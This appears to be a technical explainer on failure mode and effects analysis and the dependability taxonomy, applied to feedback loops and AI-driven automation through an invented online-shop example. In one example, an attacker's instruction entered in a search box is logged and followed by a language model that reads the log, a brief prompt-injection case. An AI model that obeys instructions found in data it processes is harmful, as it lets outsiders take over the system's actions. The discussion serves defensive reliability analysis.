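# Failure Mode and Effects Analysis for AI-Driven Automation: Fault Classes, Feedback Loops and Recovery Design

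## How failure mode and effects analysis works, and what a feedback loop is

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for working out in advance how a system can fail. Engineers go through the system part by part and list the ways each part can fail. For each failure, they trace its effects on the rest of the system and record how someone would notice it and what would limit the damage. The design team uses the resulting table, often hundreds of rows long, to decide what to change.

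FMEA comes from hardware engineering. Software now does much of the work of keeping machines and computer services running by monitoring a system and correcting it without human intervention, and some of that software contains AI models. An FMEA of such a system has to cover both the failures that the automation should repair and the failures of the automation itself. This requires the concept of a feedback loop, a cycle in which a controller measures a system, compares the measurement with a goal, acts, and measures again.

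### Origins

FMEA began in US military reliability work. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, dates the concept to 1949 and a US military standard. The Reliability Analysis Center's *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993), a guide written for a US Air Force laboratory, credits NASA, which did not exist until 1958. Space programs adopted the method early. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Failure Modes, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)*, a practice sheet from NASA's center for robotic spacecraft, lists Viking, Voyager, Magellan and Galileo as missions that used it. Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s and in 1988 published a manual applying it to manufacturing processes as well as products.

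For decades, most engineers followed the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), whose scope section excludes software. *Recommended Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA) Practices for Non-Automobile Applications* (2001), a successor from the engineering society SAE, includes software and lists planning fault recovery among the uses of the analysis.

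### The worksheet

The columns below follow the Department of Defense standard but use plainer words. The example is an invented row for a workshop air compressor, whose motor normally stops when a pressure switch senses that the tank is full.

| Column | What the analyst enters | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Item | The part under study | Pressure relief valve |
| Function | What the part must do | Let air out when tank pressure passes a set limit |
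| Failure mode | One way of failing to do it | Stays shut above the limit |
| Cause | The process or defect behind the failure mode | Corrosion on the valve seat |
| Local effect | Consequence for the part itself | No air escapes |
| Next-level effect | Consequence for the assembly that contains the part | Tank has no protection against overpressure |
| End effect | Consequence for the whole system | None while the pressure switch works; if the switch fails too, the tank may burst |
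| Severity | The worst that could come of it | Catastrophic |
| Detection | How an operator or maintainer finds out | No sign in normal running; a periodic test of the valve |
| Response | A design feature or human action that limits the effect | A separate high-pressure cut-out stops the motor |

Failure mode and cause are easy to mix up. The Reliability Analysis Center gives the example of a transistor that no longer conducts between two of its terminals. The open circuit is the failure mode, because an observer can measure it from outside, and the crack in the silicon that produced it is the mechanism. Whether something counts as a failure mode also depends on the level of the analysis. A tank without overpressure protection is an effect in the row above, but it would be a failure mode with its own row in an analysis of the whole compressor.

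Effects therefore travel upward through the levels, and engineers decide how to handle them at each level in turn. At the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, engineers first try to remove a failure mode by changing the circuit. If that does not work, they look for a backup or a workaround in the subsystem. Any failure mode whose effects still reach the system level goes on a list of single points of failure, and the project must either correct each one or formally accept the risk.

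The detection and response columns matter most for recovery. The Department of Defense standard requires the analyst to describe what the operator would see, including when the indicator itself has failed and shows something false. The analyst should also consider what happens if the operator reacts to a warning in the wrong way. None of this helps if the table arrives after the design is finished. The standard's foreword acknowledges that the greatest criticism of the method "has been its limited use in improving designs", which it attributes to late analyses and to analysts working apart from the designers.

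### Ratings and the risk priority number

A table of several hundred rows needs an order of priority. The military approach starts with four severity categories, from catastrophic (death, or loss of the aircraft or ship) down to minor (an unscheduled repair). Where failure data exist, the analyst can then compute a criticality number for each failure mode:

C = β × α × λ × t

Here λ is the part's failure rate, α is the share of its failures that take this form, t is the operating time, and β is the probability that the failure mode, once it happens, leads to the stated severity. In the Reliability Analysis Center's example, a transistor fails 0.12345 times per million hours, and open circuits make up 9% of its failures. If every open circuit were fatal (β = 1), a 1,000-hour mission would have an expected loss rate of about 11 per million missions. According to the guide, such figures should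 not be taken at face value, because analysts often supply α and β from judgment.

The car industry took a simpler route. A team rates each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity (S), for occurrence, meaning how likely it is (O), and for detection (D), where 10 means that the team has almost no chance of catching the problem. In car manufacturing, detection mostly means catching it in a test or inspection before the product reaches a customer, which is a different matter from a driver noticing it on the road. The product of the three ratings is the risk priority number (RPN), which runs from 1 to 1,000:

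RPN = S × O × D

A failure mode rated 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 6 for detection has an RPN of 120, and so does one rated 8, 3 and 5. But a severity of 10 can mean danger to a person without any warning, and an 8 is less severe, so a team that works through failures in order of RPN has no reason to start with the one that might kill somebody.

Multiplying the ratings is a problem because they are only ranks. An 8 is worse than a 4, but the rating tables don't establish that it is twice as bad. If a table labeled the top severity 20 instead of 10, the order of severity would stay the same, but the first of the two failure modes above would score 240 against 120. A score that changes with the choice of labels cannot carry much information about risk. The military formula avoids this defect because it multiplies probabilities, rates and hours, which gives a meaningful result if the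 values are reliable.

Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, found that the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings produce only 120 distinct values, unevenly spaced. A hazardous defect that occurs without warning in one vehicle in three and an equally common flaw in fit and finish can both have an RPN of 360, because the flaw is harder to detect at the design stage. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization in a Failure Modes Effects and Criticality Analysis* (2005) lists the same faults and adds that the RPN is unevenly sensitive to changes in the ratings. One extra point of occurrence adds 81 to the RPN when severity and detection are both 9, but adds 4 when both are 2. Wheeler does not object to the three rankings themselves, and proposes sorting by severity first, then by occurrence, then by detection.

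The car industry moved in that direction in 2019, when the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) in the United States and its German counterpart, the VDA, merged their manuals into one handbook. AIAG (2019) announced that a rating called Action Priority would replace the RPN. A team looks up its three ratings in a table, which gives a priority of High, Medium or Low. The table gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence, then to detection (Gray, 2019). For a High priority, the team must improve the design or its controls, or document why the existing controls are enough. The handbook recommends the same for Medium and makes it optional for Low.

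The new Action Priority table often ranks failures differently from the RPN. Barsalou compares ratings of 10, 6 and 2 with ratings of 2, 6 and 10. Both give an RPN of 120, but the first combination is High priority and the second is Low. Panyukov, Kozlovskii and colleagues (2022), in *FMEA Risk Analysis on the Basis of Action Priorities*, found High priorities with an RPN as low as 54 and Low priorities with an RPN as high as 210. Some ties remain. The earlier pair, 10-2-6 and 8-3-5, are both Medium, although only the first falls under the handbook's recommendation that management review any High or Medium item with a severity of 9 or 10. Action Priority indicates how urgently a team should act, but it is not a measure of risk, and it relies on the same subjective ratings as the RPN.

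A less noticed addition to the handbook, a supplement on monitoring and system response, may matter more for automation. It covers failures that happen while the customer is using the product. It replaces the occurrence and detection ratings with frequency and monitoring, so analysts assess whether the system or the driver can notice the failure and respond in time.

### What the table leaves out

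FMEA has two limits that better ratings do not fix. The first is that the method requires analysts to treat each failure as the only one in the system while they trace its effects. This keeps the work manageable, since a system with 1,000 failure modes has 499,500 pairs of them, but a plain FMEA therefore misses accidents in which several things go wrong together.

The Department of Defense standard makes two exceptions to the rule. If nobody can detect a failure, the analyst must also consider the effects of a second failure. If the item is a safety device or a backup, the analyst must assume the emergency that calls for it. Without these exceptions, a relief valve that sticks shut would look harmless in the analysis, because it does no harm in normal operation. But the exceptions mostly cover pairs of failures that the analyst can see are connected. They are less useful for common-cause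 failures, in which several parts fail together for one reason. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory therefore requires a part-by-part analysis of the circuits that link redundant units, where a fault in one unit could reach its backup.

The other limit is that an FMEA contains only the failures that somebody thought of. Under the standard, the analyst should ask whether each output could come too early, fail to come, come and go, fail to stop, drop out during operation, or degrade. The list ends with "other unique failure conditions", which the analyst has to identify without further prompts. Tables from earlier projects help with failures that have happened before, but much less with a new kind of component.

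Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction. It starts with one unwanted event, such as a burst tank, and traces it back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. It can therefore represent accidents that need two or more failures at once, but only for the events the analyst chose to start from.

### Feedback loops

A feedback loop has four elements: a process to be controlled, a sensor that measures something about it, a controller that compares the measurement with a goal and selects an action, and an actuator that carries out the action. Then the sensor measures again. In home heating, the process is the room, the sensor is a thermometer, the controller is the thermostat and the actuator is the boiler. If the goal is 20 °C and the thermometer reads 18 °C, the thermostat turns the boiler on, then turns it off once the reading passes 20 °C. Nobody has to predict how cold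 the night will be or whether someone will leave a window open, because the loop responds to the measured temperature. But the loop works only if the measurement is right. If the thermometer sticks at 18 °C, the boiler never stops, even though the boiler and the thermostat are both working as designed.

Software engineers have adopted this scheme. *Self-Adaptation in Industry* (Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2022) describes loops that monitor a software system and its surroundings, reason about its goals, and adapt it when conditions change. IBM promoted the idea in the early 2000s through its autonomic computing initiative, which aimed for computer systems that would configure, optimize, heal and protect themselves, relieving operators of routine repair and maintenance.

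The standard design for such software is MAPE-K, which stands for monitor, analyze, plan and execute, with shared knowledge. The everyday case is a cloud service that adjusts its own size. Suppose an online shop runs on four servers and a sale begins:

- *Monitor:* the software collects response times and finds that pages now take 1.5 seconds to load.
- *Analyze:* it compares this with the target of half a second, sees that all four servers are busy, and concludes that the shop needs more capacity.
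- *Plan:* it works out that two more servers should be enough, and checks that six is within the spending limit.
- *Execute:* it starts the two servers and sends some of the customers to them.

The knowledge is the information the four stages share: the target, the spending limit, the number of servers now running, and the record of earlier sales. The loop measures again a minute later, and it shuts down the extra servers after the sale. The shop is the managed system, and the software that monitors and resizes it is the managing system. In older terms, the sensor monitors, the controller analyzes and plans, and the actuator executes.

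Each stage can follow a few fixed rules, as in this example, but an AI model can replace the rules at several points. It can interpret the signals, for instance by turning camera images or free-text error logs into data that later stages can use. It can make the diagnosis, for instance by attributing slow pages to a failing database when a simple rule would have attributed them to a surge in customers. It can also choose the action, perhaps one that no engineer listed beforehand. The effect of a mistake depends on the stage where it occurs. A misread signal gives every later stage wrong information, while a wrong diagnosis leads to a repair that doesn't fix the fault, such as adding servers when the database is broken. If one model does all three jobs and also judges whether the repair worked, a single misreading can make the diagnosis, the repair and the final check wrong.

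## How the dependability taxonomy classifies faults, errors and failures

An FMEA lists causes, failure modes and effects in separate columns, and a recovery mechanism that removes one of them often leaves the others in place. It therefore needs more precise terms than everyday English, in which an automated monitor's misread signal, wrong diagnosis and useless repair are all called errors. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out a vocabulary that many computer engineers now use. It grew out of a terminology committee that two professional bodies formed in 1980, and it covers anything from a single logic gate to a network of computers with human operators.

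### Dependability and its attributes

Dependability is "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". The service is the system's behavior as its users perceive it, and a user can be another system. Avižienis and colleagues add a second definition that can be used as a test: a dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Real systems fail, so somebody has to decide what frequency and severity of failure are acceptable.

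Dependability has five main attributes:

- *Availability:* the system is ready to deliver correct service.
- *Reliability:* it goes on delivering correct service.
- *Safety:* it has no catastrophic consequences for users or the environment.
- *Integrity:* nobody and nothing alters it improperly.
- *Maintainability:* people can repair and modify it.

Security combines availability and integrity with a sixth attribute, confidentiality, which means that information reaches only authorized people. The attributes can conflict. For example, software that shuts a machine down at every doubtful reading improves safety but reduces availability. Autonomic computing, which IBM promoted, mainly serves maintainability.

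### From fault to failure

A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. A fault can stay dormant for years until some input or condition activates it.

The online shop from the previous section illustrates the whole chain. Its managing system measures how long pages take to load and adds servers when the average exceeds half a second. Suppose that, because of a programmer's mistake, the component that collects load times records a zero whenever a page request times out.

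1. *Fault:* the faulty line sits in the code for months. No requests time out, so it is dormant.
2. *Activation:* a sale begins, requests start to time out, and the faulty line runs.
3. *Error:* the collector's memory now contains zeros that should not be there.
4. *Propagation:* the collector computes an average from them. If seven requests in ten time out and the other three take 1.5 seconds each, the average is 0.45 seconds.
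5. *Failure:* the collector passes this figure to the analysis stage. Its service is now wrong, so the collector has failed.

The wrong figure is an external fault for the analysis stage. Since 0.45 seconds is better than the target, the analysis shows spare capacity, and the managing system shuts down one of the four servers. This shutdown is a failure of the managing system and an external fault for the shop. With three servers, more requests time out, and more zeros enter the average. In a feedback loop, the failure at the end of a chain can cause new faults at its start, so that each round makes the next one worse.

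The same thing happens with hardware. *Dependable and secure computing*, a set of university course slides from 2020–2021, describes a broken sensor reporting that a turbine has stopped. The control system sends more steam, and the turbine speeds up until a safety mechanism shuts it down.

The starting point of the chain depends on who is analysing the failure. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* (Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, 2001), a forerunner of the taxonomy, notes that one could keep asking why programmers make mistakes or why circuits fail, and that the concept of a fault "serves to stop recursion". A programmer would trace the shop's trouble to one line of code. The shop's owner, who bought the managing system from a supplier, might stop at "the scaling software is faulty". Analysts make the same choice when they pick the level of an FMEA.

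Many errors never become failures. A backup may correct the wrong value, or the system may overwrite it or never use it. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) applies the 2004 definition of an error to language-model agents, programs that carry out tasks by choosing actions and observing the results. It identifies 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs on web and desktop tasks, and the agents recovered from 725 of them without outside help. One agent, looking for a flight, typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar, recognized the problem on the next step and reopened the airline's site. In 172 of the 725 cases, the record shows no separate moment of recognition, and the agent got past the error as it kept working. A monitor that intervenes at every error would therefore interrupt many agents that were about to recover.

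### The eight distinctions and the 31 classes

Avižienis and colleagues classify faults by eight distinctions, each with two values:

- *Phase of creation:* the fault arises during development or during operation. Repairs and upgrades count as development.
- *System boundary:* it is internal or external to the system.
- *Cause:* it is natural or human-made.
- *Dimension:* it originates in or affects hardware, or it does so in software.
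- *Objective:* it is malicious or nonmalicious.
- *Intent:* it is deliberate or nondeliberate.
- *Capability:* it is accidental, or it results from incompetence.
- *Persistence:* it is permanent or transient.

In this taxonomy, a deliberate, nonmalicious fault is a bad decision, such as leaving out a check to save money or processing time. The person meant to do it but did not realize it was a fault, and often nobody does until the system fails. A nondeliberate fault is a mistake the person did not know they were making. Organizations, as well as individuals, can be incompetent. The example in the 2004 paper is the $1.5 billion wasted on a failed attempt to replace the US air traffic control system. A board of inquiry or a court may have to decide whether a harmful mistake was an accident or incompetence.

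Eight two-way distinctions allow 2⁸ = 256 combinations, but only 31 are likely, and most of the others make no sense. Natural faults, such as those caused by lightning, affect only hardware, and the distinctions of objective, intent and capability do not apply to them. Intent and capability do not apply to malicious faults either, because the attacker means to do harm. Development faults are all internal and permanent. The only internal faults that arise during operation are physical deterioration, since program code does not wear out. The 31 combinations consist of 11 classes of development faults, 2 of deterioration and 18 of external faults.

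The 31 classes fall into three overlapping groups. The development group contains 11 classes, the physical group (all faults that affect hardware) contains 18, and the interaction group (all external faults) contains 18. These add up to 47 rather than 31 because 16 classes belong to two groups. For example, a mistake in the design of a chip is both a development fault and a physical fault, and radiation that disturbs a computer is both a physical fault and an interaction fault.

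The scheme fits poorly when a model continues to learn after release. Faults introduced by that learning are internal software faults that arise during operation, and none of the 31 classes combines those properties. An analyst could treat every update as maintenance, and therefore as development, but the system would then re-enter development without the acceptance tests that normally end that phase. The 2004 paper allows for further combinations.

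*Dependability and its Threats*, a slide presentation by three of the same authors, Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, gives rough figures for how much each group matters. It attributes about 60% of nonmalicious failures in systems such as transaction servers to development faults. In larger, controlled systems such as commercial airplanes and the telephone network, human interaction accounts for 40–50% and development faults for 15–20%. According to a footnote, closer analysis can often trace the human interaction faults back to development. The figures are over twenty years old, but the footnote is still a good reason to check for development faults before entering "operator error" in the cause column.

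The table below classifies four faults in the online shop. The first is the collector bug. In the second, a cosmic ray changes a bit in a server's memory. In the third, a team trains a model to diagnose slow pages, but many database failures were mistakenly labeled as surges in customers when the data was prepared. In the fourth, an attacker types an instruction into the shop's search box. The text is logged, and a language model that reads the log follows the instruction.

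| Distinction | Collector bug | Cosmic ray | Mistrained model | Poisoned input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phase of creation | Development | Operation | Development | Operation |
| System boundary | Internal | External | Internal | External |
| Cause | Human-made | Natural | Human-made | Human-made |
| Dimension | Software | Hardware | Software | Software |
| Objective | Nonmalicious | Does not apply | Nonmalicious | Malicious |
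| Intent | Nondeliberate | Does not apply | Nondeliberate | Does not apply |
| Capability | Accidental | Does not apply | Accidental | Does not apply |
| Persistence | Permanent | Transient | Permanent | Transient |
| Group | Development | Physical and interaction | Development | Interaction |

Small changes to the example would change the class of each fault. If the team had known its data contained few database failures and decided not to pay for more, the training fault would be deliberate. If an attacker had planted the wrong labels, the training fault would be a malicious development fault, like a logic bomb that a programmer hides in code. If the attacker's text stayed in a document that the model processes every day, the poisoned input would be a permanent fault.

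An external fault usually needs a vulnerability, an internal fault that allows it to do harm. Here the vulnerability is that the model follows instructions it finds in the data. If the FMEA lists only the attacker as the cause, the team would consider filtering the log. Listing the vulnerability as a cause too would lead them to also consider restricting what the model can do.

The taxonomy identifies the origin of a fault well, but it is less useful for predicting how hard the fault will be to remove. It classifies the collector bug and the mistrained model the same way on all eight criteria. A programmer can correct the bug in a minute and test the correction, but to fix the model, the team has to find the bad labels, retrain it and check that it has not become worse at something else.

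### How failures differ

Avižienis and colleagues describe failure modes from four viewpoints.

The taxonomy first classifies failures by whether the content or the timing of the service is wrong. The collector's figure of 0.45 seconds is a content failure, while a correct figure that arrived ten minutes late would be a timing failure. When both are wrong, the service has either halted or become erratic, for example by sending random figures at random moments.

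A failure is also classified as signaled if a detection mechanism detects the problem and warns the user. Otherwise it is unsignaled, as with the collector, whose figure looked healthy. The detection mechanism can itself fail, by missing a real failure or by raising a false alarm. Many engineers call an unsignaled wrong result a silent failure, but in the 2004 paper "silent failure" means that a component delivers nothing at all, which other components can often detect easily.

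Software built on AI models seems prone to unsignaled failures. Shah et al. (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, collected 13,602 documented faults from 40 systems built around AI agents. They concluded that many of these faults "do not fail transparently", because weak error handling and sparse logging hide the cause.

When a service has several users, its failures can be consistent or inconsistent. If the collector sends the false figure of 0.45 seconds to both the analysis stage and the operator's dashboard, the failure is consistent. If the dashboard receives the true figure instead, the failure is inconsistent, or Byzantine. The operator then sees slow pages and a managing system removing servers, with nothing on the dashboard to explain the removals.

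The last viewpoint is severity. In a minor failure, the harm is about as large as the benefit that correct service would have provided. In a catastrophic failure, the harm is orders of magnitude larger than that benefit, or the two are not comparable. The levels in between, and the acceptable probability for each level, depend on the application.

Designers can limit how a system fails. To an acceptable extent, a fail-halt system fails only by stopping, and a fail-safe system has only minor failures. The shop would have been better off with a collector that stopped reporting when requests timed out, because the analysis stage can check for a missing figure much more easily than for a plausible wrong one.

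### The four means, and the steps of recovery

The taxonomy has four means of achieving dependability. Fault prevention keeps faults from arising, through careful design and construction. Fault removal finds and corrects them, through testing, review and maintenance. Fault forecasting estimates how many remain and what they could do. Fault tolerance keeps the service correct when faults are present. Avižienis and colleagues place FMEA under forecasting. The detection and response columns of the FMEA table record where the system needs fault tolerance, but the analysis doesn't repair anything.

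Fault tolerance begins with detecting an error. Concurrent detection runs while the system delivers its service, and preemptive detection runs while the service is suspended, as when a computer tests its memory at power-up. Recovery then consists of error handling, which removes the error from the system's state, and fault handling, which stops the fault from producing another error. The definitions below follow *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, and the examples show the collector bug after it has led the managing system to wrongly reduce the shop from four servers to three.

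| Technique | Half | What it does | In the shop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rollback | Error handling | Returns the system to a saved earlier state, called a checkpoint | Restore the saved setup of four servers |
| Rollforward | Error handling | Puts the system in a new state that has no detected errors | Switch to a preset emergency setup of eight servers |
| Compensation | Error handling | Uses redundant information to correct the error | Run three independent collectors and use the middle figure |
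| Diagnosis | Fault handling | Identifies the location and type of the fault | Trace the zeros to the collector |
| Isolation | Fault handling | Excludes the faulty component | Stop using the collector's figures |
| Reconfiguration | Fault handling | Brings in a spare or reassigns the work | Take load times from the servers' own logs |
| Reinitialization | Fault handling | Checks and records the new arrangement | Update the settings so that every stage uses the logs |

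The shop needs to restore the fourth server, because it is down to three in the middle of a sale, and to isolate the collector, because otherwise the bug remains and the next wave of timeouts will shut the server down again. Engineers can also combine techniques, such as trying rollback first and then rollforward if the error persists. None of these steps corrects the faulty line of code. That takes maintenance, which by definition needs someone or something from outside the system.

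Compensation and isolation have other meanings outside the taxonomy. In databases and business software, compensation is an action that offsets an earlier one, such as a refund for a mistaken charge. Control engineers use "fault isolation" to mean determining the type and location of a fault, as in IFAC's *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*. The taxonomy's term for this is diagnosis. If a table lists "isolate the fault" without explanation, one engineer may disconnect a component while another may only locate the fault.

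Some systems use compensation all the time, without waiting to detect an error. This is called masking, and it can hide a gradual loss of protection. If the shop ran three collectors and used the middle value, it would not notice that one had failed until a second one did. Practical designs therefore combine masking with error detection.

The effectiveness of a fault tolerance technique is called its coverage, which is the probability that the technique works once a fault or error of a given class has occurred. Coverage falls short mainly because the recovery mechanism has faults of its own or because its designers made wrong assumptions about the faults it would meet. Components may fail in unexpected ways, or they may fail together when the design relied on their failing separately. For example, three collectors that run the same code will all record zeros for the same timeouts, so the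 median of their figures will also be wrong. Adding more copies of the collector would not prevent this common-cause failure. Recovery mechanisms also need protection, so they should have their own rows in the FMEA.

### Solid and elusive faults

Whether a retry is worthwhile depends on whether the fault is solid or elusive. A fault is solid if engineers can reproduce its activation, and elusive if they cannot do so systematically. The collector bug is solid because every timeout produces a zero. An elusive version might corrupt the average only when two requests finish at the same instant while the server is under heavy load. According to Avižienis and colleagues, most development faults remaining in large, complex software are elusive because they depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests. Their effects resemble those of transient hardware faults, so the taxonomy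 groups the two as intermittent faults.

A retry repeats the operation, perhaps after a rollback. If the fault is elusive, the rare combination of conditions that activated it has probably passed, so the retry succeeds even though nobody has found the bug. The same input will activate a solid fault again, and running a second copy of the program does not help. Tolerating a solid development fault requires a separately designed program that performs the same function, an approach called design diversity. A failed retry is still useful because it shows that the fault is not intermittent.

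This distinction is not one of the eight, but a later version of the scheme, in Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, lists activation reproducibility beside persistence. The distinction matters a good deal for learned models. A model that always gives the same output for the same input repeats its mistakes exactly, so its faults are solid. Many language models generate their output partly at random, so a second attempt can succeed even though the model has not changed. Something else then has to determine which answer is right.

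Rollback has a similar limit. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several language-model agents work together. In 35 runs, restoring the agent's state to just before the fault would have been enough. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated it. A language model produced these counts by judging the records under a written protocol, and nobody has rerun the agents to test them.

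### Competing definitions

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, notes that the meanings of "fault", "error" and "failure" vary between standards and adopts the definitions in ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, an international vocabulary for systems and software engineering. In that vocabulary, an error is either a wrong system state or a human action that produces an incorrect result, and a fault is the manifestation of an error in software. A programmer's slip is therefore an error that precedes the fault, whereas in the dependability taxonomy an error always follows a fault.

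Other sources also define these terms differently. *The landscape of software failure cause models* (2016) matches "error" in an IEEE software glossary to "fault" in the taxonomy. In *Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2023), an error is a mistake in the source code and a fault is the abnormal behavior it produces, which is the reverse of the 2004 order. The meaning of "failure" varies much less, and in all these works it is roughly that the system does not do what it should. A team can avoid most of this confusion by describing what specifically goes wrong in each row of the table, such as "collector records zero for a timed-out request", and by stating once which definitions it follows.

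### Wrong answers without a specification

The taxonomy is harder to apply to learned models. Suppose the shop's team corrects its labels and retrains the diagnosis model, which now gives the right cause in 95 cases out of 100. One night it attributes slow pages to a surge in customers when the actual cause is a failing database. It is not obvious that the model contains a fault, because nobody specified which answer it should give for that exact set of measurements or promised that it would always be right.

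*Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) argues that a wrong classification does not necessarily indicate a bug, because statistical models cannot guarantee complete accuracy. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) notes that many experts would just as readily call such mistakes features of machine learning as bugs, and warns that presenting them as unavoidable can make it harder to assign blame. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) defines a machine-learning bug as an imperfection in the data, the learning program or the framework that creates a mismatch between existing and required conditions. This definition helps only if someone has stated the required conditions.

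Avižienis and colleagues judge a failure against the system's function, or what it is intended to do, not against the written description of that function. A system can therefore comply with its specification and still fail, in which case the fault is in the specification, which may omit something or rest on an unwarranted assumption. Sometimes people recognize the failure only by its consequences, and Avižienis and colleagues concede in the 2004 paper that failures can be "subjective and disputable".

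By that standard, the wrong diagnosis is a failure of the model, whose function is to find the cause of slow pages. Whether the model is dependable depends on how many failures are acceptable. Five wrong diagnoses in a hundred may be fine if an engineer reviews each one, but far too many if software acts on them immediately. The fault is hard to identify because there is no faulty line of code. The analyst may blame a gap in the training data, the choice of model, or the decision to let the managing system act on a diagnosis without checking it. That decision is often the most useful entry in an FMEA, because the team can change it without making the model perfect.

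Car engineers have separate terms for hazards that can arise without any malfunction, which the standard ISO 21448 covers. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that the standard attributes these hazards to functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in the specification or limits of technical performance. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes a chain in which an insufficiency, such as an object detector that misses too many obstacles, meets a triggering condition on the road and produces an erroneous output, which leads to hazardous behavior by the vehicle. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) treats a missed object as an "output insufficiency", separate from the errors and failures of the older standard ISO 26262. The chain from insufficiency to hazardous behavior closely resembles the sequence of fault, activation, error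 and failure. Its main advantage for an FMEA is that it prompts the analyst to name the conditions under which a working component is not good enough.

*A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) takes its definition of failure from the 2004 paper and extends it to semantically incorrect text. It defines a fault as the root cause of a failure, which may lie in the data or the model's design. This is convenient for classifying incidents, but it omits the error between fault and failure, the stage at which a monitor could still intervene.

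Wang and colleagues retain all three terms and supply the missing specification task by task. They write it as

S = (G, I, A, B)

where G is the outcome the agent should achieve, I the conditions that must remain true, A the actions it may take and B its budget. A failure is a violation of this specification, and a fault is only a "candidate cause". An agent that completes its task by an unauthorized action has therefore failed, even if the user is happy with the result. In 4 of the 95 failed runs, they placed the original fault in the task description itself. In 40, the agent made a wrong decision although it had adequate information.

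Khlaaf raises a more basic objection, that FMEA is unsuitable for AI systems whichever definitions are used. Hardware parts fail at random, at rates engineers can measure, whereas software failures are systematic, meaning that they result from the design and recur under the same conditions. Khlaaf adds that analyzing components separately misses failures that emerge only from the whole system.

The point about random failures is a strong argument against numerical ratings. According to the 2004 paper, engineers had no generally accepted probabilistic basis for evaluating safety with respect to accidental development faults, the class that includes the mistrained model. An occurrence rating for such a fault is therefore largely a guess. The point about emergent failures also holds for a plain FMEA, which traces one failure at a time. But an analyst does not need a failure rate to work out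 what a wrong diagnosis would do to the shop, how the managing system could detect it, and what should happen next.

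## Building the analysis for a software feedback loop: a worked example

Space agencies and the US aviation regulator give engineers guidance on doing FMEA on software without using failure rates. They wrote it for spacecraft and rockets, but most of it also applies to a loop that adds and removes servers.

### What changes when the item is software

A manufacturer that has sold thousands of relief valves can estimate how often they corrode, but program code does not corrode. NASA's guidance on software FMEA describes software as "either functional or already broken (but no one knows it)". To rate occurrence, an analyst would have to know how often the conditions that activate a dormant fault will arise, and often nobody has thought of those conditions.

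The guidance therefore mostly drops the occurrence rating. According to the FAA's *Guide to Reusable Launch and Reentry Vehicle Software and Computing System Safety* (2006), a software FMEA usually rates only severity. *Software dependability and safety* (2012), a handbook from the European space standards body ECSS, advised against giving a software failure mode a numerical probability, because no available model could estimate it with an acceptable margin of error. The replacement edition, ECSS (2017), leaves probability out of software criticality.

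For hardware, analysts can identify failure modes from experience with the same type of part. The FAA notes that such experience often does not exist for software, so analysts start from general classes of error, such as mistakes in calculation, data, interfaces and logic. ECSS asks them to consider at least three possibilities for each function: the software does not perform it, performs it wrongly, or performs it at the wrong time. NASA provides two worksheets, one for data and one for events, which are actions the software takes. The table below combines these lists and applies them to a loop that manages servers.

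| Failure mode | In data | In an action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing | No load reading arrives | The order to start servers never reaches the cloud provider |
| Wrong | The reading is 9% instead of 90% | The loop removes five servers instead of adding five |
| Late | The reading arrives after the calculation that needed it | New servers start after the shop has already failed |
| Stale | The last reading repeats while the real load changes | The loop carries out a plan it made for earlier conditions |
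| Repeated | The same reading counts twice in an average | The same order runs twice |
| Out of order | An older reading overwrites a newer one | Customers go to a server before it is ready |

Stale data need a separate entry because a stale value was once correct, so it passes any plausibility check. The FAA's sample worksheet for an imaginary rocket includes an example. If the function that reads the engine's temperature and pressure sensors stops working, the rocket may keep operating on the last readings and never command the engine to shut down. The proposed remedy is separate software that checks whether the function has finished its work.

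Order and timing matter for actions too. NASA gives the example of a high-rise building whose ventilation dampers are slow to open. If the control software starts the fans too early, the air pressure can wreck the dampers, even though every command was correct.

### How deep to go, and what it costs

SAE describes three levels of software FMEA:

- *Functional:* the analyst asks how each function could fail, such as "calculate the number of servers". This can start before anyone has written code.
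- *Interface:* the analyst examines what passes between components, such as the message that carries a load reading.
- *Detailed:* the analyst takes single variables and instructions in the finished code, assumes that each one is wrong, and traces what follows.

The detailed level takes the most work. SAE recommends it mainly for systems whose hardware doesn't protect memory and data transfers against corruption. It is also a poor fit for a learned model, because an analyst can't say what any one of its millions of internal numbers is supposed to do. That leaves the functional and interface levels, where the analyst can still ask what happens if the model's answer is missing, wrong or late.

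A software FMEA covers the effects of software failures. Recovery software also has to respond properly when something else fails, and ECSS's *Failure modes, effects (and criticality) analysis (FMEA/FMECA)* (2009) includes a companion analysis for that. For each hardware failure, the analyst records which signal triggers the software, what the software does, and whether that action could damage the hardware or spread the failure.

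A component's developers often cannot tell how its failures would affect the whole system. In that case, ECSS tells the supplier to write "Propagates through interfaces" in the effects column and pass the row up to the system's analysts, who fill in the rest. This entry is more useful than a guess because it shows that the row is unfinished.

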